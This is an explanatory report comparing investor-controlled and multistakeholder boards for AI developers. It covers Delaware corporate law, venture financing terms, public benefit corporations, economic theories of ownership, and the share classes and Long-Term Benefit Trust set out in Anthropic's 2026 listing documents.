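# Multistakeholder governance of AI institutions compared with investor-controlled boards

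## Who controls a company and what sharing control means

Multistakeholder governance gives binding power over an organisation to groups affected by its decisions, such as workers, users, civil society organisations or governments, which need not own any part of it. In an ordinary company, investors hold that power. Which arrangement suits artificial intelligence became a practical question when OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both departed from the ordinary form. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces both decisions to the worry that developers who seek only profit will make unsafe choices when those choices bring in more money.

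Both companies changed rules that are otherwise fairly standard. Most large American companies take their rules from Delaware.

### How shareholders control a company

Shareholders elect a company's directors. The directors hire and fire the executives who run the business, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* gives the management of a company to its board, so shareholders cannot order the chief executive to launch or withdraw a product. Their control comes from electing and removing directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, they elect directors every year, normally with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. Someone with 51 percent of the votes can therefore usually fill every seat. A majority of the shares can also dismiss a director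 at any time without giving a reason, although the default rule requires a cause if directors serve staggered terms.

Shareholders vote directly on a few decisions. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires their vote for most changes to the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which is the company's founding document. If a change would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class must approve it in a separate vote too. Shareholders also vote on mergers, and the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires their vote to sell substantially all the company's assets or close it down. Approval usually requires a majority of all outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

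Even here, the directors generally have to act first. A charter amendment starts with a board resolution. So does a dissolution, unless every voting shareholder consents in writing. Shareholders who want to sell a company against the board's wishes have to replace the board.

### What venture investors add

Young technology companies often raise money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in private companies and hope to sell them later at a profit. These funds usually receive preferred stock, whose holders get paid before common stockholders when someone buys the company. They also negotiate for more control than their votes alone would give them. The standard terms appear in a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry body.

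NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, reserves some board seats for directors elected by the preferred shareholders, voting as a separate class. Common shareholders elect others, and all shareholders vote together on the rest. Only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so a founder with most of the votes cannot dismiss a director the investors chose. The charter also contains "protective provisions", which list actions the company may not take without the investors' consent. These include selling or merging the company, amending the charter, and issuing new shares that rank equal to or above theirs. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, the list tends to be short in the first rounds of fundraising and to grow in later ones.

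Investors can also influence a company through staged funding, in which they promise money in instalments and release each one on a set date or when the company reaches a milestone. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now include terms for this. A company that will run out of cash before the next instalment has good reason to listen to its investors, however few board seats they hold.

Investors also want board seats because a veto lets them block a sale but not start one or replace the chief executive. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, studied who held the seats in 7,780 startups between 2002 and 2017. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two came from venture funds, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent. At the first financing, founders and executives controlled 47 percent of the boards. By the fourth, venture funds controlled 62 percent.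 Many companies passed through a stage in between, which Ewens and Malenko call "shared control", where neither investors nor executives had a majority and an independent director broke ties. Workers and users had no part in this arrangement.

The same data show that the balance of control depends on how badly a company needs the money. After Amazon launched its cloud computing service in 2006, some kinds of startup no longer had to buy expensive hardware at the outset, and venture funds became less likely to control their boards than the boards of other startups. More generally, venture funds controlled 60 percent of companies first financed in 2003 after their second financing, compared with about 25 percent of those first financed in 2013. Private capital grew more plentiful over that period.

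### Votes and money can come apart

*Control rights* are powers to appoint and remove directors, to approve or block major decisions, and to amend the governing documents. *Economic rights* are claims on profits, dividends and the proceeds of a sale. A company's charter can divide the two in almost any way, so a share need not carry a fixed combination of them.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with an equal claim on profits. The founder owns 20, investors own 70 and employees own 10. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one, so the founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 percent, and can elect the whole board. The investors have only 25 percent of the votes, but if a buyer paid $1 billion for the company, they would collect $700 million and the founder $200 million. This arrangement, called founder control, limits investors' power without giving employees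 or anyone outside the company more say.

Suppose the company now issues one more share, to a trust, that carries no claim on profits but elects three of the five directors. The trust then chooses a majority of the board, and the founder's 200 votes fill only two seats. Delaware law permits this, and it also permits a charter to give directors unequal votes. If one director on a five-person board has five votes and the others have one each, that director can outvote the other four combined, five to four. Working out who controls a company therefore requires counting directors' votes as well as seats.

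Shareholders can also receive sale proceeds out of proportion to the number of shares they hold. In an example from NVCA, a company has 100 preferred and 100 common shares, and each preferred share is entitled to $1 before common shareholders receive anything. If the company sells for $150, the preferred holders receive $100 and the common holders $50, even though the two groups have equal votes if each preferred share converts into one common share. The preferred holders would do better by converting and taking half only if the price were above $200.

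### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and courts normally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the *business judgment rule*, as the State of Delaware describes it, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors made it carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

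These duties are the same no matter who selects the director. A director selected by a venture fund owes them to all the shareholders, not just the fund, as notes to the NVCA model charter point out. The same would be true of a director selected by workers. That director could argue for the workers' view in the boardroom but could not simply act as their delegate.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors' goal is long-term value for shareholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). In practice, directors still have a good deal of discretion. A board that delays a product for more safety tests can say that an accident would cost shareholders more, and a court is unlikely to disagree. Directors have less discretion when control of the company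 is for sale, because the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision requires them to seek the best price reasonably available.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company that also pursues a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but the statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

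Those affected people normally cannot sue if the board gets the balance wrong, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock may sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. For a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion of stock. A user injured by a product may still have a claim under other laws, but cannot ask a court to rule on how the board weighed users against profits. Even when qualifying shareholders sue, a safe harbor protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report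 unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Until July 2026, there was almost no case law on what PBC directors owe shareholders in a sale of control, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). That month's ruling, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC whose mission is to help international students pay for higher education (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). In early 2025 MPower was short of cash and close to breaching the terms of its debts. A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives, then accepted an offer from two existing lenders, whose combined holding could rise from about 25 percent of the common stock to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that *Revlon* does not bind PBC directors and dismissed the claim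 under the safe harbor.

The shareholders had made that fairly easy by conceding that the committee was independent and attacking only its search for a better deal, not how it weighed students or the mission. Greco and Guarnera note that the court left open whether it might examine a PBC board's balancing more closely in a future sale. Still, the ruling matters to any company that fears a rich buyer would drop its mission, because the directors no longer have to take the highest bid. But the deal handed control to two lenders, and PBC law gave MPower's students no say in it.

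Legal scholars have long doubted that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form makes much difference. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists their objections: stakeholders cannot sue, shareholders can sue but courts defer strongly to directors, and directors of ordinary companies already have most of the same freedom. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that a PBC can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. The PBC statute changes what directors must consider, but shareholders still elect them, so a PBC can have an investor-controlled board like any other company.

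### What counts as sharing control

Investors and founders share control of a company when another group can decide something against their wishes, such as appointing a director, blocking a sale or refusing a change to the charter. Promising to consult that group, or to keep its interests in mind, does not give it a share of control.

Because Delaware law ties the election of directors to stock, the simplest way to give such a group a seat is to issue it a special class of shares with the right to elect a director. A company's charter can also give votes to its bondholders, and an organisation can have members instead of shareholders, with one vote per member by default.

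In AI policy, "multistakeholder" more often describes a forum. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) gives two examples, the Partnership on AI and a network of experts at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both bring together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to improve how AI is governed. Such a forum may change what a company considers acceptable, but membership gives no power to appoint the company's directors or veto its decisions.

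People without formal power can still influence a company's decisions through pressure. In 2018 Google's management withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to classify drone footage, after workers protested and the press covered the story. But the workers had no vote on the decision, and their success did not oblige management to give way the next time.

### Representatives, guardians and advisers

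A *representative* is a director or delegate whom a defined group, the *constituency*, chooses and can replace. Representatives vote on decisions that bind the organisation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to worker cooperatives, where employees choose the board, and to credit unions and mutual insurers, where customers do. They suggest that AI safety organisations or a government could choose some of an AI company's directors in the same way.

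*Guardians* also have binding votes, but their duty is to a mission, and neither investors nor an outside constituency chooses them. Sitting guardians often pick their own successors. This lets them refuse a profitable but dangerous product without risking their seats, but it also makes careless guardians hard to remove. In an American nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. A purpose trust, which has a stated aim but no individual beneficiaries, has no obvious plaintiff, so its founder must name someone to enforce it or leave that to a court.

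An *adviser* gives advice that the organisation does not have to follow. Anyone may appoint one, and the organisation receiving the advice can usually end the arrangement. Attending board meetings does not necessarily give someone more power than an adviser has. Microsoft, for example, held a nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board for a time, which let it attend meetings without taking part in decisions.

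Job titles don't reliably show which of these someone is, and founders often neglect the power to remove directors. If a company invites its staff to nominate a director but gives them no class of shares, a majority of the shareholders can dismiss that director the next day under Delaware's default rule, so the shareholders keep control.

Boards fall into four kinds, depending on who holds these powers. They also differ in exit, meaning how the people behind the board can leave and what they take with them.

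| | Investor-controlled board | Founder-controlled board | Guardian board | Multistakeholder board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Investors' shares elect a majority | Founders' extra votes elect a majority | Guardians choose their successors, or a mission trust names directors | Each constituency chooses its own directors |
| **Removal** | Investors, by majority or class vote | Founders | Other guardians or the trust | The constituency that chose the director, if the rules provide for it |
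| **Duties** | To the company and its shareholders; in a PBC, the three-way balance | The same; extra votes do not change them | In a nonprofit, to its purpose; in a company, as for any other director | Those of the legal form, not to the constituency alone |
| **Measure of success** | Financial return | Financial return and the founders' own aims | The mission, which may be hard to measure | Several aims, which the groups must weigh against each other |
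| **Access to information** | Broad for directors, narrow for shareholders | The same, but founders who are executives see more | Broad for guardians on the board; by agreement for a trust outside it | Broad for directors; constituencies depend on what directors may share |
| **Exit** | Investors sell their shares or the company | Founders sell, or step down and keep their votes if the charter allows | Guardians resign with nothing to sell | Workers quit and users switch, with nothing to sell unless they own shares |

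Many boards combine directors chosen by investors with directors chosen by others. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, for example, propose that a government appoint one or a few of an AI company's directors, but never a majority. Such directors would have more access to information than shareholders do. Delaware law entitles any director to examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, whereas a shareholder must make a demand under oath, show a proper purpose and is usually limited to a fixed list of documents. But on a nine-member board with equal votes, the other eight directors could still outvote a single public director on every decision.

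## Deciding whether stakeholders should share control

Giving workers, users or the public a binding vote in a company slows some decisions and may deter investors. Anyone designing an AI institution has to weigh these drawbacks against what the votes would achieve, and consider what ordinary laws could achieve without them.

### The case for sharing control

The argument for sharing control starts with people who have no contract with the developer. A customer who dislikes a model can cancel the subscription, and an engineer can ask for better terms or quit, but someone whose voice a fraudster clones with the same model has no such options. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*. An investor-controlled board has a financial reason to prevent it only if it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers for the company.

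In principle, the law could make a company pay for all the harm it causes others. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales doubt that it can in practice. Governments cannot write rules that capture every externality, and some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to clean up. In their example, leaving coal unburnt is easier than removing its emissions from the atmosphere. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be deciding not to train a model with a dangerous ability. People inside the company make that decision, perhaps months before a regulator hears of the project.

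The last premise is that people affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it. *We need to democratize AI*, by the political philosophers Landemore and Tasioulas, applies this to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed itself within days. They think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four people had made a decision of public importance and barely explained it to the staff or anyone else. Landemore and Tasioulas want decision-makers to at least give reasons, and they propose citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

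*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead attributes the board's defeat to Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace, which together forced Altman's return. An assembly might have made the decision to fire him harder to dismiss, but it could not have stopped the engineers from leaving.

The democratic argument also depends heavily on the premise that regulation is inadequate. People affected by a factory's smoke also have a claim to a say, but they usually exercise it by voting for lawmakers, not for the factory's directors. Landemore and Tasioulas reply that state regulation is too slow. If they are right, that supports giving the public some power inside the company, but it does not show that a particular group's representatives would use that power to reduce harm.

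### The claims of people who help build the company

A separate argument concerns people who contribute to the company. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) starts from a problem that arises when several people invest in a joint project, cannot easily take their investment elsewhere, and cannot tell who produced which part of the result. Suppose an engineer spends three years learning one laboratory's training systems. Much of that knowledge is worthless to another employer, and nobody can say how much of the next model's revenue it produced. If the team fixes everyone's share in advance, each member can slack off, but if they divide the money afterwards, they will waste effort fighting over it, and the engineer may decide not to spend three years learning the systems.

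Blair and Stout argue that a corporation solves this by having everyone hand control to a board. The directors coordinate the work, divide the proceeds and settle disputes. Their job is to protect the investments of the whole team, which includes shareholders, managers, ordinary employees and possibly creditors.

Team production theory undermines the idea that a company simply belongs to its shareholders, but it does not support giving workers or users board seats. Blair and Stout conclude that neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should control directors directly, because a director who answers to one part of the team is a poor judge of disputes within it. The board they describe is closer to a board of guardians. The theory also offers little to victims of voice cloning, because they were never part of the team.

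Blair and Stout were describing listed companies, whose shareholders have little practical power over directors. *Team Production Revisited* finds that their model still describes such companies fairly well, although shareholders have gained considerable power since 1999. The model fits a startup less well if venture funds hold most of the board seats, because investors then control a board that is supposed to be neutral.

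### Why investors usually own companies

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) makes the most developed economic case against sharing control. He defines owners as the people who both control a firm and receive its profits. They are nearly always a single group of the firm's *patrons*, the people who sell to it, buy from it, work for it or supply its capital. He calls an investor-owned company a "capital cooperative".

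A firm can exploit patrons who don't own it if it is the only buyer or seller, if they have made investments that tie them to it, or if they can't check what they are getting. Owning the firm removes its reason to exploit them. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American farmers could not judge what was in commercial fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own.

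Ownership has costs as well. Owners bear risk, have to supervise managers, and must agree on what they want. Hansmann's prediction is that ownership will tend to go to whichever group makes the combined costs lowest:

$$\min_j \left( C^{o}_{j} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} C^{c}_{ij} \right)$$

Here $C^{o}_{j}$ is the cost of ownership by group $j$, and $C^{c}_{ij}$ is the cost of contracting with group $i$ when group $j$ owns the firm.

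Hansmann thinks the difficulty of reaching agreement often determines whether stakeholders should share control. Firms with two or three owners can include quite different kinds of people, but large groups of owners almost always have very similar interests. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a reason to work harder but avoided arguments. Investors are easy to unite because they all want a return on the same shares. A board that answers to investors, workers and users together gives up that advantage.

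His evidence is mostly which kinds of firms survive, and he acknowledges that rigorous measurements of these costs are scarce. Survival is also weaker evidence where law or tax favours one form of ownership.

### A frontier laboratory and a small developer

Two invented examples illustrate Hansmann's comparison. One is a frontier laboratory, which trains the most capable models and needs billions of dollars in outside funding. The other is a small developer whose model summarises medical notes for twenty hospitals. The figures below are also invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

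| Owners | Cost of ownership | Contracting with investors | Contracting with workers | Contracting with users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier laboratory** | | | | | |
| Investors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Workers | 200 | 900 | 0 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Users | 600 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,600 |
| **Small developer** | | | | | |
| Investors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Workers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
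| Users | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A frontier laboratory's need for capital decides the question in favor of investor ownership. If investors did not own the laboratory, they would have to lend to it, and they would charge high interest because much of the money would go to computing time and salaries, which lenders cannot repossess. Ownership by users would also be hard to manage because there are so many of them and they want different things from the product. ChatGPT, for example, passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and its users include students, software companies and government ministries.

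User ownership is the best option for the twenty hospitals. They can meet in one room, want much the same product, and have the expertise to supervise its managers. They also have good reason to fear an outside owner, who could raise the price once they have rebuilt their record-keeping around the model. Their fees can cover most of the modest budget.

The answer changes again if the small developer relies on donations to make a speech model for a language whose few speakers cannot pay. Donors cannot easily see what their money bought and are too scattered to supervise the developer. Hansmann's solution for such cases is a nonprofit, which has no owners and may not distribute profits to those who control it.

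Hansmann's formula counts costs only for people who deal with the firm. It leaves out anyone who has no contract with the firm but is harmed by its models, such as the victim of voice cloning. An arrangement can therefore be cheapest for the firm and its patrons and still be bad for society. In the example, user ownership of the frontier laboratory costs $1.1 billion a year more than investor ownership, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced harm to outsiders by more than that. Limited powers are much easier to justify than a transfer of ownership. Suppose investors keep their shares and most of the board, but a public body can veto the release of certain models. If the veto costs $150 million a year in delays and more expensive capital, it has to prevent only slightly more than $150 million of harm a year.

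### Managers with too many masters

The economist Michael Jensen raised a different objection in a 2001 article on stakeholder theory. He argued that a manager told to serve several groups, with no rule for trading off their interests, has no goal, and nobody can tell whether that manager has failed. The manager can excuse falling profits by citing safety, or poor safety by citing the need for revenue. Jensen proposed judging managers by the company's long-run value.

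This is a serious problem for any charter that lists several interests and leaves management to balance them. It matters less if each group has power over a defined subject. A safety representative who can block a release needs a standard for when to do so, but not a formula for converting safety into profit. Even with such a standard, a chief executive can still play rival representatives on the board against one another.

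Some evidence suggests that weak supervision by owners does less damage than Jensen's objection implies. Charitable or mission-based foundations control many companies in northern Europe, and Hansmann reports that such companies made up half the value of firms on the Danish stock exchange. They seemed to perform as well as investor-controlled companies. But these foundations usually have one main purpose and may still want high profits, so their companies' performance doesn't show how well a board divided among several groups would work.

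### Promises from directors whom investors choose

In August 2019 the chief executives of many large American companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, promising to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) examined whether the companies then changed their behavior. Most of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards. Of twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, ten amended their governance guidelines over the following year, but only S&P Global added anything about corporate purpose, and it presented care for other stakeholders as a way to benefit shareholders. Non-executive directors at the twenty companies received on average 56 percent of their pay in stock, and none of the companies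 mentioned stakeholders when explaining how it set that pay.

Bebchuk and Tallarita later reviewed documents from more than 130 signatories and again found no meaningful commitment, according to Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021).

Company documents are indirect evidence, since a company might treat people better without rewriting its guidelines. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) looks at what directors did, using the terms of 105 sales to private equity funds between 2000 and 2019. The sales were in 18 of the many American states with "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider workers and other groups when selling a company. Shareholders received a good premium, and executives often secured extra payments or a job with the buyer. In 95 percent of the sales, the directors negotiated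 no limits on layoffs. In the few others, the employees could not enforce the limits.

The researchers considered whether legal uncertainty or the need for shareholder approval might explain this, but concluded that incentives were the more likely cause. Directors and executives gained from a higher price, and protecting workers might have lowered it.

This is strong evidence against relying on goodwill, including at public benefit corporations, where shareholders also elect the directors. But shareholders elected the boards in these studies, so the findings are not evidence against letting stakeholders choose directors. If directors serve the people who appoint and pay them, changing who appoints them should change what they do. Bebchuk and Tallarita write that directors' incentives will continue to favour shareholders unless companies make major changes to how they appoint directors.

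Bebchuk and Tallarita also oppose stakeholder elections, but on other grounds and much more briefly. They ask how many seats each group should get, how millions of changing customers could hold an election, and what would keep a director elected by customers loyal to them. They add that a majority could outvote that director, and that a board of people with opposing aims might work badly. These difficulties are real, though Bebchuk and Tallarita support them with reasoning, not data. They also vary by group. A company knows who its employees are and can give them a ballot, and some European countries already require large companies to seat worker directors.

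The danger of choosing the wrong group is more specific to AI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits, push AI companies towards profit just as shareholders do. An engineer with $10 million of stock may have more to lose from a delayed product than a pension fund. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which favours giving workers and the public more power in AI companies, concedes that well-rewarded employees cannot be relied on to act in the public interest.

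### Regulation, liability and licensing

Bebchuk and Tallarita would protect stakeholders through law instead. A law binds every company in its jurisdiction, while a board seat affects only one. They also fear that promises of better corporate behaviour will weaken the pressure for legislation. Genuine stakeholder seats could have the same effect if a laboratory with two public directors told lawmakers it no longer needed regulating.

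Hansmann's history shows when regulation can replace ownership. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, only mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, could sell whole-life insurance in the United States. Customers did not trust an investor-owned insurer to keep enough money to pay them decades later. Then states began to regulate insurers' reserves, and investor-owned companies could compete. This worked because an insurer's obligations are fairly easy to calculate and its investments fairly easy to inspect. Attempts to protect lenders by regulating the investments of ordinary companies mostly failed, because those investments are much harder to judge from outside.

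Some problems in AI development are easier to regulate than others. A regulator can require a company to report an accident or run a specified test before release. It is harder to write a rule against rushing a safety team, or against choosing a research project that makes later accidents more likely. A director with access to internal records and the expertise to understand them could notice such problems earlier, but would need enough votes to act on them.

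Liability makes a company pay for harm after the fact, so it requires less foresight from regulators, but it works badly when the harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose at most the $50 billion company, so their expected loss from the accident is $50 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm. Hansmann notes that limited liability towards accident victims is arguably inefficient, and may survive because potential victims are too hard to organise. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage.

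Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases certain models, so it acts before harm occurs. It also applies to the company's competitors. However, the licensing body must be able to judge a model as well as its developer can, and companies that want quick approval may put pressure on it. Licensing gives the public a veto without a seat on the board, so where a competent licensing body exists, a public director with the same veto would add little except earlier information.

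### What rivals do

Even a well-designed board may achieve little if competitors release the products it rejects. Suppose a laboratory rejects a product that would cause $100 million of expected harm, and there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will sell an equivalent. The rejection then prevents only $20 million of expected harm, plus any benefit from the delay. If the rival's version would be twice as harmful, the rejection instead raises expected harm from $100 million to $160 million.

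One Project's *How to Make AI* argues on these grounds that a single democratic process should set rules for all AI companies. Citizens would decide which risks are unacceptable, and experts would work out how to comply. That would answer the objection wherever the rules apply, but foreign competitors create the same difficulty for a national law as domestic competitors do for a single company. Another obstacle is that a proper global citizens' assembly might take years, so the article in Noema suggests starting with an online consultation through the large AI platforms. A consultation could show what people want, but it would not bind anyone. The experiments in public input that OpenAI funded in 2023 were not binding either.

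The competition objection applies equally to a cautious founder or a board of guardians, so it gives more reason to doubt restraint by a single company than to prefer investor control. It is strongest when a laboratory considers withholding a product that rivals can readily copy, although a company with a long technical lead may gain useful time even then. It is weaker for decisions that a rival cannot make in the laboratory's place, such as how to treat its own staff, protect its users' data or secure its most dangerous model against theft.

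### When shared control is worth its cost

The case for giving a group binding power is strongest when most of these conditions hold:

- Investors would predictably decide a particular matter differently from the people it affects, and outsiders cannot observe the matter well enough for regulation or licensing to settle it.
- The affected group can choose and replace a competent representative at a reasonable cost, and its members broadly agree on that matter even if they disagree on others.
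- The representatives and the people who choose them do not stand to make large profits from the decision they are meant to restrain.
- The power is strong enough to change the result. A veto over a short list of decisions may do this more cheaply than several seats that the rest of the board can outvote.
- The company can still raise the money it needs. *Shared Code* expects this to be harder for a new company than for an established one like Anthropic.
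- Rivals cannot quickly undo the benefit, or the same restrictions apply to them.

The hospitals' developer meets nearly all of these conditions and could reasonably give its users full control. A frontier laboratory has trouble meeting several, particularly those about money and rivals, so anyone designing its governance should start with the few decisions that could most harm outsiders and ask who could be trusted with a veto over each.

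## Reading who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given someone other than their investors the power to choose most or all of the company's directors. Readers need several documents to work out who holds that power and what could stop them from using it. A charter sets out the classes of shares and their votes, but a trust agreement, a contract between shareholders or a promise to a state official can change how much control those votes give.

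### Five questions to ask

The same questions work for any AI company:

1. Who appoints each director? List every seat, including empty ones, with the share class or body that fills it. Then look for directors with extra votes or the power to break ties.
2. Who can remove each director? Note whether removal requires a reason or someone else's consent.
3. Who can amend these rules? Look for the majority required, separate votes by class, and any date or event that ends a power.
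4. Whom must the company consult or notify? Advance notice gives people time to act, but no power to stop anything.
5. Who can enforce the rules? They need the right to sue and enough information to know when to use it.

If an answer is another body, such as a trust or a foundation, the same questions apply to that body. Its members may be guardians who choose one another, or people the company's founders picked.

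A listed company answers many of these questions in its prospectus, the document that describes its shares to buyers, but the contracts it files as exhibits can matter as much. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits in October 2026. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two terms in them that a list of shareholders would not reveal: a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake and an arrangement under which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares held by two charities.

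Descriptions of who controls these companies can become outdated within weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October, described a seven-member board to which preferred shareholders elected one director, common shareholders two and a mission trust four. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed plans under which its founders' votes would fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Readers relying on the earlier description would credit investors with a seat they have lost.

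### What each Anthropic share can do

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day trading began, reports the same division of power between the founders and the trust.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
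| **A** | Public shareholders, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total while Class F exists |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few matters, including disputes over one of the trust's directors |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
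| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The "general vote" covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The 50.1 percent and the four seats are therefore separate powers and cannot be added together.

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which gives the fund a large claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say in how the company makes them. These figures imply roughly 17 billion shares before the listing, of which the founders together owned about 10 percent.

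The same is true of Amazon and Google for their Class N shares, which generally convert into Class A shares and gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of additional stock around the listing. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, bought about $1 billion. That is less than 0.1% of a company worth around $1.5 trillion. Any influence Broadcom has over Anthropic comes from its equipment and credit, which a count of votes does not include.

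### How long the founders keep their majority

The founders' company decides how to cast the Class F vote by a majority of the founders who remain in it, so four of the seven can currently control the vote. If the founders agreed to oppose a resolution asking Anthropic to publish more safety data, it would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Issuing more shares would not change this, because the Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

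If the founders cannot reach a majority, the votes from their special Class F share split in the same proportion as the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a resolution, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the resolution passes. Ordinary shareholders therefore have real power only when the founders disagree.

The founders' majority ends once the number of them in the company that holds the share has been below three for 90 days. They may also choose to give it up from ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the technology site TechCrunch. That option is much weaker than a fixed expiry date, because three founders could keep control for decades if they wanted to.

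Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide the general vote. But according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares would have to wait to replace the directors those shares elect. The trust would still choose a majority of the board.

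Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, use the more common version, in which founders hold shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one vote or, in one class of Alphabet stock, none. The founders' shares have long given Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet. No trust or foundation chooses any directors at either company, so the founders can elect the whole board.

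Ten-vote shares at least tie control to ownership. If everyone else has one vote per share, a founder needs just over 9 percent of the stock for a majority, and loses votes by selling. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company in total. Ten-vote shares would then give them about 17 percent of the votes, whereas the Class F share keeps them at 50.1 percent. The Class F share removes a reason for founders to hold on to their wealth, but it also means they can lose most of their financial stake in Anthropic's success or failure and still control the general vote.

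### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share. Anthropic describes it as an independent group of five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, with arrangements meant to prevent them from having any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees are guardians because neither investors nor an outside constituency can replace them.

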